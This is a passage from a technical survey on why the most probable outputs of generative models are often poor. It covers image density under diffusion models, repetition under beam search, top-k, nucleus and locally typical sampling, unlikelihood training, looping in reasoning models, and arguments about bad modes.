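That correlation may overstate how well file size predicts density among ordinary photographs. The 1,344 pictures were 192 at each of seven blur settings, including no blur. Blurring both shrinks the file and raises the density, so much of the correlation could come from differences between blur settings.

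### Optimizing a scene towards high density

Some generators aim for high density by design. *DreamFusion* (2022), by Ben Poole and colleagues, makes a three-dimensional object from a written description with a diffusion model that has only learned from flat pictures. The program represents the object by a set of adjustable numbers θ, renders it from a random angle as a picture x, and adds noise ε. The diffusion model then estimates the noise as ε̂, and the program changes θ along

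w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ

where w(t) is a weight for the noise level. Over thousands of steps, this moves the renderings towards pictures that the diffusion model rates as dense at many noise levels. The method, score distillation, optimizes one object instead of drawing a random sample.

Poole and colleagues, citing Nalisnick and colleagues, noted that the mode of a high-dimensional distribution can be far from its samples. They hoped that using many noise levels would avoid this problem, but reported that their method, DreamFusion, often gave oversaturated, overly smooth results with little variety. The lack of detail fits what Karczewski and colleagues found. But DreamFusion also used very strong guidance, which can itself oversaturate pictures, so high density alone may not explain the flaws.

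### How widely the densities of real photographs spread

The typicality test treats a picture as unusual if its density is far from the average. When applied to single pictures, the test assumes that nearly all real pictures have about the same log-density, as Gaussian samples do. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) tested this assumption in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*.

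Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the negative log-density of a noisy picture directly. Training on the score alone would not be enough. If the data form two separate clusters, the score shows how density changes within each one, but there are no data between them to show which is denser. Adding noise spreads the clusters until they merge, so they also trained the network to predict how the log-density changes as the noise level rises, which connects the two clusters. At the highest noise level the distribution is practically a Gaussian, and its known entropy fixes the absolute scale. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise whose strength differs between directions.

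Guth and colleagues then computed the density of 50,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels, that the network had not been trained on. They measured it in decibels per dimension, (10/d) log₁₀ p(x), where d is 4,096. The values spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, so the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest.

The log-densities of samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian have a standard deviation of about 0.05 decibels per dimension. The curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to the photographs has a standard deviation of about 4.1, more than 80 times as large. The ratio is similar in Karczewski and colleagues' table, which covers a different network and uses the model's own samples instead of real photographs. The log-densities of their ordinary ImageNet samples have a standard deviation of 0.81 bits per dimension, almost 90 times the value for a Gaussian with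 as many dimensions.

The photographs with the highest probability density show small objects on a blank, often white, background, and those with the lowest are full of fine texture. Changing a photograph's brightness had little effect on its density, while raising its contrast lowered it. Blending two photographs usually raised the density.

Probability density varies by a factor of 10^14,000 across photographs, but the densest ones do not dominate because there are so few of them. As with the Gaussian shell, less dense images occupy a larger volume, which offsets their lower density, and Guth and colleagues conclude that the two effects must almost cancel.

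They also measured how many directions a picture can vary in. They add noise of variance t to a picture x, giving y, and let the network estimate the original:

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · average of ‖x − E[x | y]‖²

If a picture has many plausible neighbours, the network cannot separate noise from detail, and its error is large. For textured photographs, d_eff was close to the full 4,096 even at fairly high noise levels, but it was much lower for the images with the highest probability density. A field of grass rearranged in any of thousands of ways is still a picture of grass, but almost any change to a white background adds something new.

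### What remains of the typical set

Shannon's theorem still applies to a batch of photographs because they are drawn independently. As the batch grows, its average log-density converges, however widely the log-densities of single photographs vary. This is why the typicality test could detect a batch of ten house-number images more easily than a batch of two.

Not every typical picture has a log-density close to the average. Every one would if log-density were a sum of many nearly independent contributions, as it is for coin tosses. ImageNet looks more like the mixed sources in Shannon's account, where a sample's log-probability depends on what kind of sample it is. An image of a house number may therefore have a density well above the average for photographs and still fall within the range that photographs span.

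The most extreme pictures are harder to fit into that range. The high-density samples in Karczewski and colleagues' table lie 7 to 12 standard deviations from the average of ordinary samples. The ImageNet samples are the closest to the average, and their distance is less remarkable because ImageNet's distribution has a long tail at the dense end. On Guth and colleagues' fitted curve, about one photograph in 20,000 would lie as far out. A tail is a less plausible explanation for the high-density faces, at 12 standard deviations, because FFHQ has no photographs of near-blank scenes to fill it.

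### Error, complexity and coordinates

These high probabilities may be errors in the networks' estimates. The networks train only on real photographs, and training doesn't check the density they assign to blank or blurred images. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee their density estimates are accurate outside the region where the data lie. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models captured low-level statistics but not the content of the images.

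Ordinary training noise cannot explain why models rate some images more probable than real photographs. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, and when each half held 100,000 pictures, the networks gave almost the same density to every picture. Both networks had the same design, so they could still share an error. Flows, autoregressive models, autoencoders and diffusion models all show the effect, which makes an error specific to one design unlikely. An error common to all of them remains possible, but testing for it would require the true density of photographs, which is unknown.

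The complexity of the pictures explains more of the evidence. The negative log-density of a picture, in bits, corresponds to the length of its shortest code under the model. A picture with little detail needs a short code, so even a perfect model of varied photographs would give plain ones a high density. Karczewski and colleagues offer much the same explanation for their cartoons. The explanation fits Guth and colleagues' photographs especially well, because the plain pictures among them are real photographs. It is weaker for blurred faces, because a perfect model of sharp portraits could give a heavily blurred one almost no density. A high density there may be an error that favours simple pictures.

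The choice of coordinates also matters. Images of house numbers are the less probable of the two sets in Glow's noise coordinates but the more probable in pixels. However, house numbers were also more probable under Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN, and its probabilities, assigned to the 256 possible levels of each pixel, do not depend on coordinates. A change of coordinates can therefore change which image has the highest density, but it cannot explain the whole effect.

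Even an exact density would be a poor guide to which kinds of picture are common. Guth and colleagues consider two kinds of picture that make up shares f₁ and f₂ of the data and are spread evenly over volumes V₁ and V₂. Each kind has density f/V, and volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose 99% of photographs are textured and 1% are plain, and the textured ones vary twice as much in each of 4,096 directions. Their volume is then 2^4096 times as large, and a plain photograph has about 10^1,231 times the density of a textured one. The most probable single picture would therefore be plain, even though only 1% of the photographs are.

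## Repetition in text chosen for high probability, 2018 to 2026

The opening of a story can be continued in far more ways than a sentence can be translated. A program that searches for the most probable continuation often repeats the same phrase. In 2018 Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin found that searching for probable text produced poor stories, so they instead drew each word at random from a short list of the most probable ones. The repetition became widely known in 2019 through OpenAI's language model GPT-2.

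### What beam search did to GPT-2

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued it with a beam search of width 32. The continuation mentions a study by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeats the university's name over and over. Ordinary sampling did not loop, but it drifted into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Beam search with a width of 64 or more ended the text right after the prompt, much as translation models can produce an empty translation.

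Holtzman and colleagues compared methods by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token (in natural logarithms). A perplexity of 12 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Under GPT-2, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and text from a beam search of width 16 had a perplexity of 1.48. At these values, a 200-token text from beam search is about 10^184 times as probable as human text of the same length.

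Human-written text and beam search output also differ in how much probability varies from token to token. In a human-written review of a computer part, the probability GPT-2 gave each token rose and fell sharply, because people mix predictable words with informative ones. Beam search continued the same review by repeating a phrase about the state of the art in computer vision, and nearly all of its tokens had a high probability.

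Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability GPT-2 gave to a phrase repeated many times and found that each repetition made the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, short or long, and even for phrases drawn at random.

Suppose GPT-2 gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.3 the first time, 0.8 the second, 0.95 the third and 0.99 from then on. The first copy has a surprise of 17.4 bits and the second 3.2, but each copy after the third adds 0.15. Twenty copies, or 200 tokens, have a total surprise of about 24 bits, compared with about 726 for 200 tokens of human text. The copied sentences in translation gained their advantage in the same way. A search for probable text therefore favours a loop once the text is long enough, however improbable the first copy was.

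### Top-k and nucleus sampling step by step

Ordinary sampling failed for a different reason, which Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail. GPT-2 gives tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens a tiny probability each, but together they are sampled too often. Top-k sampling, which Fan and colleagues had used, removes the tail by keeping only the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

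Take the made-up prompt "The cat sat on the":

| Next token | Model's probability | Top-k with k = 3 | Nucleus with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| floor | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| sofa | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| roof | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 |
| table | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 3, the program keeps "mat", "floor" and "sofa" and divides each probability by their sum, 0.80. With p = 0.9, it adds up the probabilities from the largest down until the sum passes 0.9. The running sums are 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93, so it keeps five tokens and divides each probability by 0.93. If the tail held 7% of the probability at every step, an ordinary sample of 200 tokens would include about 14 from the tail, and each would become part of the context for every later token.

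Top-k and nucleus sampling differ most when the distribution is very peaked or very flat. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.97, top-k sampling with k = 3 still allows two wrong tokens, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 allows only "Paris". If a thousand words are equally likely, top-k keeps three of them and nucleus sampling keeps 900.

### Results for each method

Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. They measured quality and variety together with a score called HUSE. To compute it, they trained a classifier to tell human passages from generated ones, using GPT-2's probability for each passage and people's ratings of how typical it was. Twenty people rated each of 200 passages per method. A higher score means the classifier was worse at telling the two kinds apart.

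| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
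| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Wider beams produced loops less often, but mainly because their texts were shorter. With k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common combination at the time, about one passage in eleven was repetitive.

If GPT-2 had learned the distribution of human text exactly, its samples would have had the same perplexity as human text. Ordinary samples had almost twice that perplexity, so the samples themselves were flawed. Truncation therefore both replaced beam search and corrected the samples. The translation systems that Eikema and Aziz tested did better, since their samples usually resembled human translations.

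Nucleus sampling beat top-k sampling by less than its later popularity suggests. With k = 640, top-k sampling came nearly as close to human text on every measure in the table. The HUSE scores of both methods were at first close to zero, although people liked their texts, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the original distribution back in, so the HUSE scores for top-k and nucleus sampling describe this mixture.

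### Unlikelihood training

Holtzman and colleagues suspected that human text is never the most probable text, because people avoid stating the obvious. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the training objective instead. They argued that changing the sampling method does not correct the model's faulty probabilities.

Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in ordinary training, which makes the correct next token as probable as possible. It puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding and beam search depend on that ranking. It also uses only human text, so it doesn't train the model to continue its own text, where errors build up.

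When a Transformer trained on Wikipedia articles generated text by greedy decoding, about 43% of the four-word sequences in its output had occurred earlier in the same output, against 0.5% for human text. Even when the context was human text, the model's most probable next word was among the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most probable word can repeat earlier words too often even if all the probabilities are right. Similarly, a perfect model of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time would predict heads on every toss. In Holtzman and colleagues' table, ordinary samples from GPT-2 ended in loops no more often than human text, so GPT-2 did not give loops too much probability in total, at least in passages of 200 tokens.

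Welleck and colleagues added a second term to the training loss for each token:

loss = − log p(x_t) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over the negative candidates c

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct token x_t. The negative candidates are all the tokens already in the text except the correct one, and α sets their weight. A candidate with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.99 adds 4.6. The penalty is therefore largest for repeats that the model is almost certain of.

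They then trained the model for another 1,500 updates. In about half of these, the model continued a passage by greedy decoding, and the loss penalised each token in a sequence of words the model had already used.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | The same, beam search | Perplexity of new Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Unlikelihood, both stages | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
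| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Perplexity barely changed, but the most probable text changed completely. Two models can therefore predict human text about equally well and still assign high probability to very different texts, so ordinary training hardly determines what a model's most probable text is.

Crowdworkers then compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the new model's beam search text, generated with a beam width of 10, to the old model's beam search text in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to the old model's nucleus sampling text (p = 0.9) in 47 of 80 comparisons (59%), a difference that could be due to chance. Other language researchers, who did not know which model had written which text, preferred it to the nucleus sampling text in 30 of 36 comparisons. The claim that it outperformed nucleus sampling therefore rests on a small group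 of experts. Crowdworkers preferred the human continuations to the new model's in 64% of comparisons.

Unlikelihood training also affected nucleus samples. At p = 0.9, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 1.5% to 0.07%, below the 0.6% of human text. The number of different words rose from 26,900 to 32,400, further from the 19,800 in human text. The same training brought beam search closer to human text on both measures.

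### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became rarer as models grew and their instruction data improved. It returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as a loop if some 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

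| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| The same, 7 billion | 49% |
| The same, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ, 32 billion (OpenThinker3's teacher) | 4% |

Three other models, based on Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4, looped in 43% to 54% of their responses. Loops became rarer in every model as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher temperatures.

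OpenThinker3 is a distilled model, trained on text written by a larger teacher model, QwQ. If the small version had learned QwQ's distribution perfectly, it would loop in about 4% of its responses, not 30%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The smallest OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems, apparently because they reached the answer and then repeatedly wrote that they were about to present it.

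### How a learning error becomes a loop

Real chains of thought are too complex for such errors to be traced exactly, so Pipis and colleagues trained small networks to find paths in a graph. They reran the experiments after a reader found a programming error, and the figures below come from the corrected version. The path starts at one node, leads to a junction with five branches, and must reach a goal at the end of one of them. In the training examples, each move is the correct next step with probability 0.7 and a return to the start with probability 0.3.

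A network that learned this exactly would always move forward under greedy decoding. But the correct branch is hard to identify at the junction. A network that cannot distinguish the five branches minimizes its training loss by dividing the 0.7 equally among them, which gives each 0.14. Returning to the start is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding returns to the start every time. In general, if the easy option has probability p and the network cannot distinguish the n other options, each of those gets (1 − p)/n, while the easy option keeps p.

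The trained networks behaved much as this argument implies. With greedy decoding, they moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and only 5.5% of attempts reached the goal, though choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time. On an easier graph with shorter branches, they almost never looped.

Loops can also arise when the learned probabilities are almost right. In another version, the walker chose among the five branches with equal probability and returned to the start after each wrong one. The network's probabilities deviated slightly from 0.2 and tended to favour the same branch on every visit. Greedy decoding kept entering that branch and reached the goal in 44% of attempts, compared with about 99% at positive temperatures. When the training walks favoured branches that the walker had not yet visited, greedy decoding stopped looping.

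Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave a repeated phrase a higher probability with each repetition, which keeps a loop going once it has begun. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect by making one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. The network behaved normally at the start of a walk, but the longer it looped, the closer its probability of returning to the start came to one.

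### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1 for reasoning models, partly to prevent loops. But at high temperatures the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, even when they no longer looped. Pipis and colleagues saw the same in the graph task. In a variant whose training walks sometimes tried a wrong branch, the network at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average and reached the goal in 72% of attempts, while a perfect learner would take 25 steps and nearly always reach it. In the version with almost correct probabilities, a higher temperature fixed all of the failures, and the network's walks were as short as the teacher's.

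In a contest problem about arranging pairs of letters, the small OpenThinker3 model fell into a loop. Pipis and colleagues cut its text just before the loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts, while the teacher made progress each time. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and used GPT-5 to check which ones contained a useful insight. At temperature 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the figures were 8 and 32. Raising the temperature got the student out of the loop but did not make up for the very low probability it gave to the steps it needed.

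*When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) reports a similar limit when Qwen3-8B reviewed short stories. On 200 stories, switching from greedy decoding to temperature 1 reduced the share of reviews with loops from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the measured agreement of the model's evaluations also fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48.

### Further tests in 2026

Other researchers confirmed that reasoning models loop, but disagreed about the effect of model size. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME problems and found fewer loops in larger models. It counted a loop when a model returned to a line of reasoning it had already rejected, and found many loops under both nucleus sampling and greedy decoding.

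In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) reported no significant link between looping and model size or distillation. They built a test of 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as computing a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of these, compared with at most 10% of AIME problems.

Duan and colleagues' own figures do not rule out an effect of model size. In the distilled Qwen models, which Pipis and colleagues also tested, the rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In the newer Qwen3 family, it stayed between 27% and 31%. Duan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.6 with truncation and a mild penalty on repeated tokens, whereas Pipis and colleagues found their clearest differences with greedy decoding. The data on distillation are mixed too, since a distilled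 model with 8 billion parameters had the lowest rate of all the open reasoning models, at 15%.

Duan and colleagues separated loops of digits from loops of sentences. Base and instruction-tuned models repeated digits about as often as reasoning models, but they repeated sentences on fewer than 3% of the problems, compared with 4% to 45% for reasoning models. Sentence loops usually followed repeated attempts at self-correction that began with words such as "But" or "Wait". Closed models from 2025 did better with their default settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 5% to 7% of the problems, nearly always in digits.

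### How nucleus sampling can lock a loop

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues designed to prevent degenerate text, can make a repetition loop permanent. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that once the next token of a loop has a probability of at least p, it is the only token in the nucleus, so the program must choose it. With p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.92 becomes certain, and since each repetition raises the probability further, the loop never ends. If the program lowers the temperature to 0.7 before truncating, a probability of 0.823 is enough.

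Ordinary sampling always leaves some chance of escaping a repetition loop, but it can be too small to help. If each copy of a phrase leads to another with probability 0.999, the loop will continue for at least a hundred more copies about 90% of the time.

Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short snippets up to 200 times in the input of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts had locked by the last ten copies, while none had locked under ordinary sampling.

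A common remedy subtracts a fixed penalty from the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chen and Wang show that a fixed penalty only raises the probability at which a loop locks, for example from 0.9 to 0.985 for a penalty of 2. Penalties that keep growing with each repetition can end the loop, but they can also make the output worse. DRY, a penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage, lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points.

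Text can be free of loops and still be poor. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested DRY on outputs of about 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, it cut the share of looping texts from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but judged quality changed by no more than 0.2 points. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a program that raised the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 when needed cut exact loops from 68% of outputs to 6%, but 94% of outputs then had more recurring four-token sequences than 95% of human texts. A fixed repetition penalty removed both kinds of repetition but made 73% of the outputs incoherent.

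## Explanations of the poor mode, 2020 to 2026

Researchers have given four main explanations for why a language model's most probable text is often bad. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the mode is poor | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Training leaves some probabilities wrong | Better models have better modes |
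| Information rate | People avoid text that is too predictable | The mode is dull even in a perfect model |
| Arithmetic | Many good texts divide the probability among themselves, while a bad one keeps its share whole | A perfect model can have a bad mode, and a good one appears once the bad outputs are set aside |
| Task uncertainty | Some tasks have far more acceptable answers than others | The mode is good where few answers are acceptable |

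### Errors in the learned probabilities

There is good evidence that models' probabilities contain errors, such as the unreliable tail that Holtzman and colleagues described in GPT-2.

The tail explains bad samples much better than it explains a bad mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that has perfectly learned a set of equally likely 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Its samples contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 (0.9^100) contains none. (The paper gives 10^−100, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode still has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

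An error that damages the mode has to put too much probability on a single text, and training does little to prevent this. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P is the distribution of the data and Q is the model's. Aboulalaâ stresses that the order of P and Q matters for how the model treats improbable text. The sum weights each text by its probability in the data, so a text that never occurs there adds nothing to it. The model loses only the probability that it could have given to real text.

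Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to one worthless string that never occurs in the data, and divides the other 99% in the same proportions as the data. The divergence KL(data‖model) is then −log₂ 0.99, or 0.0145 bits per text, while the reverse divergence, KL(model‖data), is infinite. Training minimizes the first. GPT-2's average loss on 200 tokens of human text is about 726 bits, so the error would raise the training loss by about one part in 50,000. This small effect on the loss may be why Welleck and colleagues could completely change a model's most probable text while its perplexity hardly moved.

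### Beam search and evenly spread information

Clara Meister and colleagues look for the cause in how people communicate. Linguists have proposed that speakers spread information evenly through what they say, a hypothesis known as uniform information density. On this account, speakers avoid very surprising words because they are hard to process, and very predictable ones because they waste effort.

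In 2020 Meister, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell used this idea to explain why beam search translates better than exact search. They showed that beam search can be described as the exact solution to a different problem, in which a text loses points for uneven surprise. The simplest version, which covers greedy decoding, gives a text y the score

log p(y) − λ Σ (s_t − m_t)²

where s_t is the surprise of the token chosen at step t, m_t is the lowest surprise that any token offers at that step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0 the best-scoring text is the mode. As λ grows, it becomes the greedy text.

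In the earlier example of a twenty-token translation, if each token has a probability of 0.7 and is the most probable at its step, the translation has a log-probability of −7.13 and no penalty. The empty translation, with a probability of 0.001, has a log-probability of −6.91 and is the mode. But its only token has a surprise 6.55 above the lowest available, which gives a squared difference of 42.9. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.43 and the empty translation's score falls to −7.34, below that of the full translation.

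On this account, beam search's mistakes are useful because they keep it from producing text with uneven surprise. An empty translation and a copy of the source, for example, both start with a very improbable token and add little surprise after it. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell also found that translations with more even surprise tended to have higher BLEU scores.

### Surprise close to the entropy

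*On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from translation to stories and summaries. Its expected information hypothesis is that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the entropy. Text with much less surprise seems dull, and text with much more is hard to follow.

Meister and colleagues generated stories with a version of GPT-2 trained on writing prompts, using greedy decoding, beam search, several kinds of sampling and minimum Bayes risk decoding. For each prompt, they estimated the entropy from 100 samples and marked a band of one standard deviation on either side. Five people rated each of 200 texts per method.

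The surprise of the human-written stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones were much less surprising. The human text and the three best-rated machine texts for each prompt fell inside the band around the entropy more often than the model's own samples, and texts inside the band had higher average ratings than texts outside it.

This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that low surprise makes a story bad. Greedy decoding and beam search produce loops, which have low surprise and also read badly, so readers who disliked only the loops would give much the same ratings. Surprise near the entropy doesn't guarantee good text either, because ordinary samples have it by definition and are often incoherent. Meister and colleagues treat human-like text as necessary for quality but not sufficient.

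### Locally typical sampling step by step

A text can reach the right total surprise by combining a nonsensical first half with a repetitive second half. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, therefore applied the criterion to every word. A text is locally typical if each of its tokens satisfies

| −log p(y_t | earlier text) − H_t | < ε

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. The target rises and falls with the context, so the rule allows the sharp changes in probability that Holtzman and colleagues saw in human writing.

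The sampler computes H_t, ranks the tokens by how far their surprise is from it, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to at least τ. It then rescales those probabilities and draws a token. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", if seven other words share the last 7% equally, the entropy is 2.41 bits.

| Next token | Probability | Surprise in bits | Distance from 2.41 | Sampling probability at τ = 0.2 |
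|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| floor | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.625 |
| mat | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0 |
| roof | 0.08 | 3.64 | 1.23 | 0 |
| table | 0.05 | 4.32 | 1.91 | 0 |
| each of seven others | 0.01 | 6.64 | 4.23 | 0 |

At τ = 0.2 the sampler discards "mat", the most probable word, because it is too predictable. Nucleus and top-k sampling always keep the most probable word. At τ = 0.9 the sampler keeps the same five words as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. When a model is nearly certain of the next word, the sampler keeps that word because its surprisal is the closest to the entropy.

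Meister and colleagues tested the sampler on stories from GPT-2 and on news summaries from BART, a model that turns one text into another. Five people rated each text from 1 to 5, with 200 texts per method. The standard errors of the average ratings were about 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

| Method | Stories: perplexity | Stories: rating | Summaries: perplexity | Summaries: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
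| Human text | 16.33 | 4.12 | 10.29 | 4.31 |
| Beam search, width 5 | – | – | 1.39 | 4.35 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 7.07 | 4.13 | 3.13 | 4.31 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 11.65 | 4.13 | 3.96 | 4.26 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 14.25 | 4.15 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 11.59 | 4.13 | 3.86 | 4.32 |

The ratings barely differ, and several methods score as high as human writers, so the test may not have been sensitive enough to show an advantage. Locally typical sampling repeated itself less than top-k sampling. Its τ = 0.2 setting came closest to the perplexity of human stories, but it had the lowest scores in both tasks on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. It scored 0.78 for stories and 0.72 for summaries, while most methods scored 0.9 or more.

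The summarization results are a problem for the information-rate explanation. Beam search summaries had the highest average rating, although their perplexity was 1.39, or about half a bit per token, against 3.4 bits for human summaries. Meister and colleagues argue that translation models often have low entropy, so the most probable words are also the locally typical ones. This argument works less well for summarization, because BART gave human summaries seven times the perplexity of its beam search output. Readers of summaries may not mind predictable text.

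Meister and colleagues also present direct evidence from human writing. They subtracted the entropy at each point from the surprise of the word a person had written, and the differences clustered around zero. But the average difference would be zero for any model whose probabilities matched the frequencies of human words, whatever speakers prefer. An average near zero therefore shows that the models were well fitted, and only the narrowness of the distribution could be evidence about speakers.

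### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Arithmetic alone can explain a poor mode, without a theory of communication. Suppose 10^20 good texts answer a prompt, and a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over them, so each has a probability of 9.9 × 10^−21. If the remaining 1% is on one string that repeats a word forty times, that string is the mode, about 10^18 times as probable as any good text.

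About one in a hundred samples from this model will be a bad text. If 1% of the training texts were that string, the model would be exactly right, and further training would not change its mode.

Whether greedy decoding produces the bad string depends on how the good texts begin. If a thousand first words are equally common among them, each has a probability of about 0.001. The first word of the bad string has a probability of 0.01, so greedy decoding takes it, and if no good text starts with that word, it can no longer produce a good text. If a third of the good texts start with "The", greedy decoding takes "The" and does not produce the bad string.

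Yoshida and colleagues state the condition for any number of texts. Let M good texts be equally likely, and let K bad ones divide a share ε of the probability. A bad text is the mode if

ε / K > (1 − ε) / M

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely translations and there are 10 equally likely bad outputs, the mode is bad when the bad outputs together have more than one third of the probability. With 2^100 possible abstracts for a scientific paper, the threshold is only 7.9 × 10^−30. If one training example in a trillion were a bad output, a perfect model of abstracts would have a bad mode, but its samples would be bad too rarely for anyone to notice.

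Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Examples include an empty translation, which can be written in only one way, and a copy of the source. Yoshida and colleagues argue that a bad mode is not evidence of an error. They don't claim that real models are perfect, and they cite work showing that a model's samples can be distinguished from its training data.

Contamination and model error are hard to separate. A model that has learned clean data but gives a bad string a probability of one in a trillion has the same bad mode as a perfect model of slightly contaminated data. Training would penalise the error by about a trillionth of a nat (one nat is 1.44 bits) per text, far too little to remove it. More training could improve samples for years without fixing the mode.

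The example treats all good texts as equally likely, but real texts are not. A bad output is the mode only if it is more probable than the most probable good text, which may be much more probable than a typical one. The mode can also be unrepresentative without any contamination. For a coin biased toward heads, the most probable sequence of flips is all heads. The most probable text in a clean distribution could be just as unrepresentative as a bad output, as the information-rate explanation suggests.

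### Searching with the bad outputs removed

One can test this by setting the bad outputs aside and looking at what remains. Yoshida and colleagues call this attribute-conditional search. They choose a property A of the output, such as its length, and look for

y* = argmax p(y | x, A(y) = a)

where x is the prompt. Conditioning removes every output without the property and multiplies the rest by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In the example with 10^20 texts, excluding the repeated string leaves only good texts.

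They began with the exact search that Stahlberg and Byrne had used on translation. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in a Chinese–English system and for 28.7% of short stories to be completed by a version of GPT-2. These two models' non-empty modes were usually good. Larger models had other problems. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, and the mode of its tuned version, Guanaco, was often a piece of the prompt.

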